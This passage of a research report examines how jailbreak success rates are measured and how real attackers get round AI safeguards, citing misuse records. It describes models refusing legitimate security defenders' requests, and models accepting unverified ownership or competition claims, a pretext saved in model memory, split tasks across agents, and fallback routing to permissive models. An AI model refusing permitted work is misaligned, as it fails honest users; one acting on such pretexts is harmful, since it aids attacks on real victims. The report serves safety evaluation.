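Attacks developed for one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. For instance, attacks developed for Gemma 3 worked in 2.4% of cases on Gemma 4, while a fresh search reached 12.3%. Most of these attacks seem to work only on the model they were developed for. Repairs by Google to old weaknesses would not be enough to explain this, because attacks developed for newer models also did badly on older ones.

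Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and results for individual categories varied widely between runs. Of the 46 replies that the main judge called harmful, a larger AI judge agreed on only 34. The fall in cybercrime is too large for these problems to explain, but they may explain smaller differences.

Gemma 3 resisted jailbreaks less well than Gemma 2 in every run, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that resistance has improved mainly because developers put effort and money into it. More capable models in a public attack competition were only somewhat harder to break. If resistance depends more on investment than on capability, that would explain how it can fall from one version to the next while capability rises.

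Neither Franco nor Maple and colleagues tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI reports that a slightly older model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says the improvement extends to longer interactions. These figures point to real progress, but they don't show which families of attack account for the 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse.

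### Whether attackers are moving

Franco set up the software to make 46,956 attempts with disguises against Opus 4.8 and 7,826 with persuasion, so the table doesn't show attackers giving up ciphers and turning to persuasion. Because the study included no older models, it also can't show that disguises once worked better and then stopped.

A defence can change the mix of successful attacks even if attackers don't change their methods. *SoK* (2026) tested the same kinds of jailbreak with and without various defences, on an AI agent that ran on a small open model. One defence cut the success rate of three methods, including a cipher, to 0%. The rate fell only from 76% to 66% for AutoDAN and from 62% to 46% for CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The methods that still worked therefore made up a larger share of successes. A different defence stopped every attack in the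 set, though a stricter filter may also block more honest requests.

These studies do measure p, the chance of success in the attacker's payoff p · v − c. Against Opus 4.8, a static disguise worked about once in 590 attempts and persuasion about once in 33. An attacker who knew this would have a strong reason to switch to persuasion, unless it cost far more or its successes were worth far less.

Success rates leave out the cost c, which matters to anyone choosing a method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes a ranking of four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt succeeded in 7.63% of attempts and a whole tree search in 8.75%. An attacker who pays for each prompt would gain little from the search, so cost could decide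 which method they choose.

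## What do records of real AI misuse show about attackers' choices?

Benchmarks measure how often each kind of jailbreak works, but not which kinds attackers choose. The best evidence of their choices comes from records of real misuse published by Cisco, Anthropic and Google. Most attackers in these records wrote in plain language, and claimed to have permission or split the work into parts that looked harmless.

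### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave logs of users' prompts on their own computers. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of logs from people who used AI for fraud, break-ins and searching for software flaws.

Talos found no sophisticated encoding in these logs. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the equipment under attack. Other users said the target was part of a bug bounty programme or a capture-the-flag competition, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose. The models often accepted such claims without proof.

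One fraudster saved the claim in the model's long-term memory, with a note that all targets were approved in advance. Every later session started from that claim, so the pretext took almost no effort per request.

Splitting up the work was also effective. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and its instructions used neutral verbs. Talos found that the operators had broken into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that the models refused. Programmers divide large projects into small tasks for ordinary reasons, so some attackers may get this advantage without planning it.

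In another case, a model objected to a bulk-mail project because the recipients had never signed up for the sender's service. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users, the model withdrew its objection and offered an innocent explanation for file names that suggested they were not.

### Refusals that came too late and refusals that held

One user with little programming knowledge asked for tools to test a home network against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails. The model asked about the target and then built the tools. It began to refuse further help only when later prompts suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and by then the basic tools existed. The refusals still hindered the user, who could not fix faults without the model and had to keep arguing with it.

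Talos's conclusion that safeguards achieved little when they engaged is too sweeping for some of its own cases. In one set of 64 sessions, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and refused to build a form for stealing passwords. But in the same set, a brief claim to own a site was sometimes enough to get help attacking it. One password attack from these sessions tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

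The analysis gives neither the number of logs nor the share of requests that the models refused, so we can't tell from it how often safeguards work. Some of the users may also have been honest. One had listed the authorised targets of a real bug bounty programme and collected more than 40 findings, which Talos thought was probably legitimate research. In other cases Talos couldn't tell. Specialists with a whole log can't always distinguish attackers from testers, so a filter that reads one dual-use request has little chance of doing so.

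### What Anthropic and Google saw

AI companies see misuse through the accounts they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

An Iranian attacker in that report was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the attacker broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests.

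Sometimes no single request would have looked wrong. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. A company that ran deceptive dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception.

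Other users changed their wording after a refusal. Claude refused to write a report on people whom Chinese police wanted to keep from protesting or filing complaints, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens. When Claude refused parts of an election-manipulation project in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building the project.

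The same pretexts appear in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Attackers posed as security researchers or as students in capture-the-flag competitions to get help from Gemini, Google's model. Google describes one attacker who asked how to exploit a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then described the task as a competition exercise, got useful help, and kept using that pretext for several weeks. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* adds that this attacker was linked to China and that an Iranian group posed as university students.

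### Who is missing from the records

All these records leave out some attackers.

| Record | Who is in it | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talos's logs | People whose logs researchers could recover | Careful attackers who deleted their logs or left none |
| Anthropic's September report | Users whom the company detected and whose cases it found notable or new | Undetected attackers and routine misuse |
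| Google's 2025 report | Users whose misuse of AI Google could identify | Attackers who passed as honest users |

Attackers who leave logs behind may also be careless about their prompts, so they may use simpler methods than others do. Anthropic's records have a different bias, because attackers who make their intentions obvious should be easier to detect. Simple pretexts and split tasks appear in both the leftover logs and Anthropic's records, which makes it less likely that either bias produced the pattern. But an attacker who leaves no logs and sends nothing suspicious would be missing from both.

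The records may also overstate how well these methods work, because investigators are more likely to find an attacker who succeeded and stayed active for months than one who gave up after a single refusal.

### A shift over time or an old preference

Safeguards may have driven attackers from ciphers to pretexts, or most attackers may never have used ciphers because a simple claim was enough. Talos's logs fit the second explanation better. They include failed attempts, so if these users had tried elaborate encodings and given up, some trace should remain. The users could have learned what works from other people or by testing on another computer, but the logs contain no sign of this.

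The attacker's payoff, p · v − c, also gives no reason to disguise a request when asking plainly works. A claim of ownership takes one sentence, while a cipher takes more effort and hardly ever worked on leading models in the benchmarks of the previous section.

There is good evidence of a different switch, from openly harmful requests to legitimate-looking ones. The attacker whom Gemini refused made this switch, as did the people who reworded their requests to Claude. These cases are direct observations of displacement, because in each one the same person was refused, changed method and then succeeded. But there are only a handful of them, and nobody has published how many refused users give up.

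Attackers do use technical tricks when the reward is large and a pretext may not be enough. Several Chinese AI companies tried to extract Claude's private reasoning to train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reports that one of them sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique. Most failed, and the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Attackers with the resources to test and adapt like this may well return to disguise if pretexts stop working.

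*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the best figures on change over time, although they cover what attackers asked for and not how they asked. It uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts were used to seek help with developing malware, and only 6.5% to seek help with moving between computers inside a victim's network.

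The most common requests changed little during the year. From the first half to the second, activity classed as developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%.

Some of that rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and an attacker who works inside a network probably leaves more detail than one who asks for a single script. The study found "defence evasion" in 84.4% of accounts, but in ATT&CK this means hiding from a victim's security software, not getting around an AI model's safeguards.

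Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one such system exploited known software flaws without human input. If more attackers work this way, more of them will send small, specialised requests, as Hephaestus did. Split tasks would then become more common even if safeguards did not influence attackers' decision to split them.

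### Why Fable is missing from the misuse cases

Anthropic states that only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and the Mythos models are not open to the general public. The distillation case appears to be that of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills.

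Stronger safeguards explain that case well. Anthropic reports that the safeguards degraded Zhipu's results until Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged that those models had weaker safeguards. This is a case of target displacement in which the attackers' own reason for switching is documented.

A researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses also ended up using weaker models. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

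Safeguards explain less about the nine influence operations in the report. Anthropic describes Fable's additional safeguards as covering cybersecurity, biology and distillation, so they would do little to stop someone who wants fake news articles. Propagandists may have found that a cheaper model writes well enough.

Fable 5 was also new. Anthropic released it during 2026, so attackers could not have used it for the whole period, and some were still using tools they had built around older models. But some people did use Opus 5 when it was new, and it drafted a grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour. Price is another possible reason, though a weak one for attackers who don't pay, such as a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys.

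Suppose there were 40 independent cases, roughly the number in the report excluding distillation, and attackers chose Fable as often as everyone else did. Finding no Fable cases would then be more surprising the more people used Fable.

| Fable's share of all use over the period | Chance that none of 40 cases involves it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Fable's absence from the cases would need no explanation if its share was 2%, but at 10% it would be strong evidence that attackers avoided Fable, failed with it or escaped detection while using it. This calculation is only a guide, because Anthropic did not publish the share in its report and chose the cases for being notable.

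Missed detection is the hardest explanation to rule out. The claim is only that Anthropic found no such misuse, and attackers who can get past the strongest safeguards may also be the best at looking legitimate. Later reports will offer a partial test. In Franco's benchmark, persuasion worked much more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. If safeguards were the main reason for Fable's absence, and if the benchmark reflects real use, those reports should include some cases involving Fable 5.1.

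### Moving to models with fewer safeguards

Some attackers switch to a model without safeguards. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a lot of time trying to overcome the first model's resistance. An "uncensored" model, which doesn't refuse such requests, then did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting system copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

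Other people automate the switch to another model when one refuses. Anthropic found a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries, including virologists at civilian and military institutions, covert access to AI models. Its developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Later they added a test that failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. A refusal by Claude hardly delayed the platform's users.

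How much an attacker loses by switching models depends on the task. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, well below what its stronger models could have given. In the payoff model, the safeguards lowered v, the value of the help. The Telegram attacker seems to have lost little, because the uncensored model was good enough for that job. Safeguards on the best models therefore protect most against attacks that need those models.

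An AI company usually can't see which model a user switches to. Anthropic learned of Zhipu's move partly because one of the models Zhipu switched to, Opus 4.6, was Anthropic's own. An attacker who switches to a model on a private computer stops appearing in any company's records, and so looks the same as one who gave up.

Counts of attackers switching to uncensored models can also be wrong. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an underground service that criminals sold as an independent model, although it ran on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers may have wrongly believed they had stopped using guarded models.

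### What refusals cost honest defenders

A company could respond to false claims of permission by refusing more requests, but security workers need help with many of the same tasks as attackers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 interactions at a competition where students defend live computer systems against professional testers. All the requests came from defenders, but AI models refused 12.2% of them outright and gave unhelpful answers to some others.

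| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell concludes that the models responded to vocabulary more than to intent. The comparison can't fully establish this, because requests with such words probably also involved riskier tasks.

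Saying that the work was authorised did not help the students. When the researchers removed the wording about authorisation from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This seems to contradict Talos, which found that claims of permission worked well for attackers. But the two studies looked at different people and probably different models. Attackers could also keep arguing until a claim succeeded, and a claim to own a particular server may work better than a general claim of authorisation.

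Both results are easier to understand if a written claim of authorisation provides almost no evidence that the user is authorised. Anyone can type one, so attackers can make the claim as often as honest users do. A model helps liars if it believes the claim and penalises honest users if it treats the claim as suspicious. Campbell argues that authorisation should reach the system through a separate, reliable signal rather than as text in the prompt.

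Campbell also says attackers face no equivalent constraint. The misuse records contradict the strong form of this claim, since models refused many of the attackers' requests too. But an attacker can lie or move to an uncensored model, while a company's security team may have to follow rules about which tools it uses.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a company checks who a user is before it allows sensitive work, so an attacker needs more than a false explanation in a prompt. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue with work that both attackers and defenders do. Restricted access to Mythos applies the same principle to a whole model, and OpenAI also has a trusted-access scheme. For the most advanced biology, Anthropic now considers trusted-user programmes the only safe option, because a classifier can't reliably recognise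 intent.

Vetting can confirm a person's identity more easily than their intentions. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they meant harm. Some of them might have passed a qualifications check. A strict check would also exclude honest people who lack an employer to vouch for them, such as students and independent researchers.

Approved accounts also become worth stealing. A criminal group that had robbed hotel-booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt to reach the model failed, although the group stole access keys belonging to other companies. A stolen key also conceals whoever uses it, because their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

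### Looking at whole accounts

A company can also connect the parts of a split task by reviewing everything an account does instead of judging each request alone. In its biology cases, Anthropic found that exchanges which look beneficial on their own can show clear warning signs of misuse when investigators read them together and in context. A wider review can also clear people of suspicion. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

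Attackers respond by breaking the link between a person and an account. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. In the smallpox-related case, a reseller did the opposite and put more than a dozen unrelated customers on one account. Suppose 60% of an attacker's requests concern software flaws, compared with 20% of an honest user's. If one attacker and 11 honest users each send the same number of requests from a shared account, only about 23% of the account's requests concern software flaws.

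Account review also requires the company to keep records of what users write. The platform for virologists sent its requests through a service that retained no data, so investigators could not later see what the requests said. Honest businesses use such services to protect confidential information, and ending them would make attackers easier to find but take that protection away from those businesses. Bans also don't always keep people out. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, and its operator was back within days.

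## When does a lower failure rate overstate the gain in safety?

When a developer tests a model on the same attacks before and after strengthening its safeguards, a fall in the attack success rate (ASR) can overstate or understate the gain in safety. The direction of the error depends on how attackers respond and how much harm the remaining attacks do.

### What goes into the rate

Attacks fall into classes, such as ciphers and pretexts. If w_i is the share of attempts that belong to class i, and p_i is the success rate of that class, then

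ASR = Σ w_i · p_i

Expected harm also depends on the number of attempts, N, and on the severity weight h_i, which is the harm assigned to one successful attack of class i:

expected harm = N · Σ w_i · p_i · h_i

A fixed-mix rate is an ASR for a set of attacks that stays the same when the defence changes. It holds every w_i still, so it responds only to changes in p_i, and it leaves out N and h_i altogether. This makes it useful for finding out what a defence did to known attacks. As an estimate of the ASR in real use, it is wrong by

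actual ASR − fixed-mix ASR = Σ (new w_i − old w_i) · new p_i

The difference is positive if attackers move towards classes that still work, as they would if they notice which attempts succeed.

The mix of attacks in a test can greatly affect the overall success rate, as Franco's tests of Claude models show. Across all four kinds of attack, 1,315 of 66,954 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, or 1.96%. The rate is this low because static disguise, which almost always failed, made up 70% of the attempts. Tree search attempts succeeded 8.52% of the time.

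The 70% comes from the study's design, since Franco tried six disguises on every request. With one disguise per request and the same success rates, the pooled figure for the same model would be about 4.5%.

| Attempts included | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1.96% | 0.93% | 52% |
| All, but with one disguise per request | 4.5% | 2.2% | 50% |
| Tree search only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 41% |
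| Persuasion only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 86% |

Fable 5 does better in every row, but the improvement ranges from 41% to 86%. The comparison in the first two rows is slightly unfair because one kind of attack covered different subjects for the two models. None of these mixes matches the records of real misuse, where most attackers used simple pretexts or split up the work.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found an even larger contrast in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a set of 67, most adapted from public sources, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced tester then put together 500 combinations from the same techniques, of which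 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini.

Neither set contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When every class of attack fails, the mix no longer matters, at least for the classes tested. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because those attacks cost too much to run at that scale.

### How switching can raise harm

Suppose a model faces 100 attacks. Ninety are crude, succeed half the time and do 1 unit of harm when they work. Ten look legitimate, succeed 30% of the time and do 5 units of harm. The developer then hardens the model so that crude attacks succeed only 2% of the time.

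| | Crude attempts | Legitimate-looking attempts | ASR | Harm | Harm if all successes are equally severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 48% | 60 | 48 |
| After, if nobody reacts | 90 | 10 | 4.8% | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| After, if 40 crude attackers switch | 50 | 50 | 16% | 76 | 16 |
| After, if all 90 crude attackers give up | 0 | 10 | 30% | 15 | 3 |

If attackers keep using the same mix of attacks, the defence cuts their success rate from 48% to 4.8%. If 40 attackers switch to another attack, the rate falls only to 16%. Total harm then rises from 60 to 76, even though a third as many attacks succeed, because the successful attacks are more severe on average. If every success were equally severe, harm would fall from 48 to 16.

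With the other figures unchanged, harm rises only if at least 30 of the 90 crude attackers switch. Likewise, a legitimate-looking success must do more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a crude one, and the attackers who switch must succeed at least 22% of the time, which they may not manage while the method is new to them.

These attackers must also have had a reason not to use the more harmful method earlier. If an attacker gains as much as the victim loses, a legitimate-looking attempt brings in 1.5 on average and a crude one only 0.5. Attackers would then choose the crude method only if the legitimate-looking one cost at least 1 more per attempt. But if it cost more than 1.5, they would give up after the hardening instead of switching. Harm therefore rises only if many attackers have costs within a fairly narrow range. A rise is more plausible where attackers gain little from the extra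 harm they do, or where they learn about the legitimate-looking method only after the crude one fails.

Comparisons between real models can also depend on severity weights. The experienced tester's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they included about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. Grok 4.5 therefore counts as safer if biological weapons have a high enough severity weight, but not if all five areas have equal weight.

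### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should state a threat model for every attack success rate (ASR). In their usage, a threat model covers the definition of success, the attackers' goals and the conditions the attackers work under. They also name two requirements for comparing ASRs. The quantities the ASRs estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

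One study reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. But it generated 392 replies to each request with its own method and picked the most promising, while it generated only one with the rival. Extra tries raise the ASR of any attack that sometimes works, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies unusually varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in a large published comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

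Repetition matters because a real attacker can usually try again. The table shows the chance of at least one success when a defence cuts the success rate of each independent try from 5% to 0.5%.

| Number of tries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

Suppose a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5% per try, and each try is independent. A test with one try per request shows a tenfold improvement, but an attacker who can make 1,000 tries will still almost always succeed. The defence does raise the average number of tries per success from 20 to 200, which is a real gain if each try costs money or risks a ban.

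An attacker can gain more by trying different versions of an attack than by repeating one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. If five versions each work on 10% of requests, union coverage is 10% when they all work on the same requests and 50% when no two work on the same request. A developer who tests only one version sees 10% in both cases.

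Nguyen and colleagues produced the ranking reversal mentioned earlier on Vicuna, an older open model. At first, the fictional-scenario attack got one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches and succeeded on 64%. When they allowed the fictional-scenario attack five replies and the rewriting attack only one search, the fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

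A developer would probably work on rewriting first after seeing only the first pair of figures, but on fictional scenarios after seeing only the second. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, with 50 requests, so it doesn't show how much the rates vary between runs. They also changed the number of searches and replies together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### Who decides what counts as success

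A rate can also fall because of what the test counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A developer could lower the attack success rate on such a test by making the model refuse harmless questions.

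Many researchers do not say what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing AI models with attacks. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge.

Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies, which two older Llama models had produced under one kind of jailbreak. A human reader found the models about equally vulnerable, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One automated judge's rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, and another's were 3.5% and 7.7%. Researchers could therefore conclude that either model was safer, depending on which of these two judges they used.

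The two judges made different mistakes. The first missed 16 of the 26 replies from Llama 3 that the human reader had counted as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The second wrongly counted 34 of the model's replies as successes. Nearly all of these were refusals, many of them to requests about bombs or other weapons.

The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 replies and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human reader counted as successes. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change the measured success rate when few attacks succeed. It matters less when comparing attacks whose success rates differ widely. All eight judges found that a second attack, which alters the model itself, worked far more often than the first. The human labels are a useful reference, but they came from one person and may contain errors.

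Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

expected measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60% if TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second.

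Displacement can cause the same problem, because a judge that works well on crude attacks may miss legitimate-looking ones. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of successful crude attacks but only 40% of successful legitimate-looking ones, and never counts a failed attack as a success. In the example with 40 switchers, the measured ASR would fall from 44% to 7%, while the true rate would fall from 48% to 16%.

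Real judges vary this way, at least between subjects. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it missed 33% of real successes in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

An adaptive test lets the attacker see how the defence responds and revise the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works. On a small open model, the best defences against fixed attacks kept the attack success rate low, but adaptive attacks raised it to as much as 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the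 defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Some researchers now think tests of a defence must include attackers who adapt to it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for attackers who know the defence they face, and names the one defence for which such a test required too many resources.

Unlike a fixed-mix rate, an adaptive test accounts for attacks changing when the defence does. But it measures what a capable attacker can achieve, not what attackers achieve on average, because it gives most of the weight in the formula to the best attack the testers can find. If the testers have more skill, time or computing power than real attackers, the result overstates the remaining danger. It is sensible to accept that error when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but the test is less useful to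 a company that wants to know how much ordinary fraud its new filter prevented.

### When the rate understates the gain

A fixed-mix rate doesn't account for attackers who give up when their attempts start losing money. Suppose a successful attack brings in 100, and each attempt costs 10 for half of the attackers and 30 for the other half. A defence then cuts the success rate from 40% to 20%. The attackers with low costs still make an average profit of 10 per attempt, but the others now lose an average of 10 and give up. If each group had been making 50 attempts, the total drops from 100 attempts with 40 successes to 50 attempts with 10 successes. The fixed-mix rate falls by half, but the number of successful attacks falls by three-quarters.

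The ASR on live traffic can be even more misleading. In the earlier example, if all 90 crude attackers give up, the live ASR is 30%, compared with 4.8% for the fixed mix, only because the remaining attackers are those the defence never affected. Yet harm falls to 15, the lowest figure in the table.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure attackers' effort. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate to get the effort per success, then compares this figure with and without the defence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives each success a score that falls as the attacker uses more of a fixed query budget. With the paper's settings, the score ranges from almost 1 for a success on the first query to 0.8 for one that uses the whole budget.

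The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a defence stops nobody but forces attackers to use 50 queries per success instead of one, out of a budget of 50. The method in *TRACE* would treat this as a 50-fold increase in the effort an attack takes, while the other method would lower the score only from about 1 to 0.8. Which result is closer to the truth depends on whether needing 50 queries is enough to put attackers off.

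Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models where they found none, they could give only a lower limit on the cost. These estimates assume the attacker has the researchers' software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn effort into an estimate of harm. Testers first measure how much time safeguards add to a harmful project. Experts then estimate how long attackers would be willing to spend on it. In their model,

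expected harm = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they will spend.

Suppose a project takes an attacker 20 days without safeguards and 60 days with them, and always succeeds if the attacker spends that long. If 30 of 100 attackers would spend at least 20 days but only 5 would spend at least 60, the safeguards cut successes from 30 to 5. A tester who keeps going until the safeguards fail would report success with and without them, and so miss the whole gain.

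The model holds the number of attempts per year constant, so it accounts for people who give up but not for people the safeguards deter from starting. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, which rules out a switch to legitimate-looking requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can set them cautiously.

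Making attacks harder also protects people only while each attacker has to do the extra work. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request. With their illustrative figures, the estimated risk took about three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer could use that time to repair the weakness.

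A defence can also reduce harm by making successful attacks less useful. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, which Nikolić and colleagues call the jailbreak tax, and the ASR doesn't measure this loss. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that add more text to a request tend to reduce accuracy more, so the ASR may understate the gain in safety if safeguards push attackers towards longer and more complicated jailbreaks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack described earlier, is an exception, because the versions that were best at getting past Anthropic's classifiers reduced accuracy no more than the others.

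Training can make failures less severe too. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way of training models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. When these models did give unsafe answers, the answers tended to contain less usable detail, an improvement that a count of unsafe answers would not show.

Other defences may leave severity unchanged. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared attacks that succeeded on three open models with and without a defence. The share of successful attacks that produced usable help differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. In that experiment, severity seemed to depend on the form of the attack rather than the defence.

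### How to tell which way the error runs

Expected harm equals the number of attempts, times the ASR, times the average severity of a success. The change in harm is therefore the product of three ratios:

new harm / old harm = (new N / old N) × (new ASR / old ASR) × (new severity / old severity)

When 40 attackers switch in the example, the number of attempts stays the same, the ASR falls to a third, and average severity rises from 1.25 to 4.75. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 1.27, so harm rises by about 27%. Judging by the fixed-mix rate alone, we would expect harm to fall to a tenth. In the example where half of the attackers give up, attempts and the ASR both halve and average severity stays the same. Harm falls to a quarter, but we would expect it to fall only to a half if we judged by the fixed-mix rate.

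To tell whether a lower failure rate overstates or understates the gain in safety, a developer needs the number of attempts before and after the defence, the current mix of attacks, the success rate for each class of attack, and the severity of the attacks that succeed. The developer also needs the judge's accuracy for each class, since it affects the measured success rates.

The number of attempts is probably the hardest to determine, because attackers who leave may have moved to a model with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu's employees did. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so other attackers have good reason to look for a weaker one.

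A developer can sometimes tell that harm fell without knowing any of these figures precisely. If the fixed-mix rate drops to a tenth of its earlier value, harm still falls unless the factors the rate leaves out combine to increase harm at least tenfold. For example, if switching triples the ASR and doubles the average severity, attempts would also have to rise by two-thirds to cancel the gain. If the rate drops only from 5% to 4%, a 25% increase in attempts or average severity would cancel the gain.

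## How can an evaluation keep track of the attacks that remain?

An evaluation can keep track of the attacks that remain if it reports each class of attack separately and testers write new attacks after every change to the defence. Several evaluators already publish parts of such a report.

### The procedure

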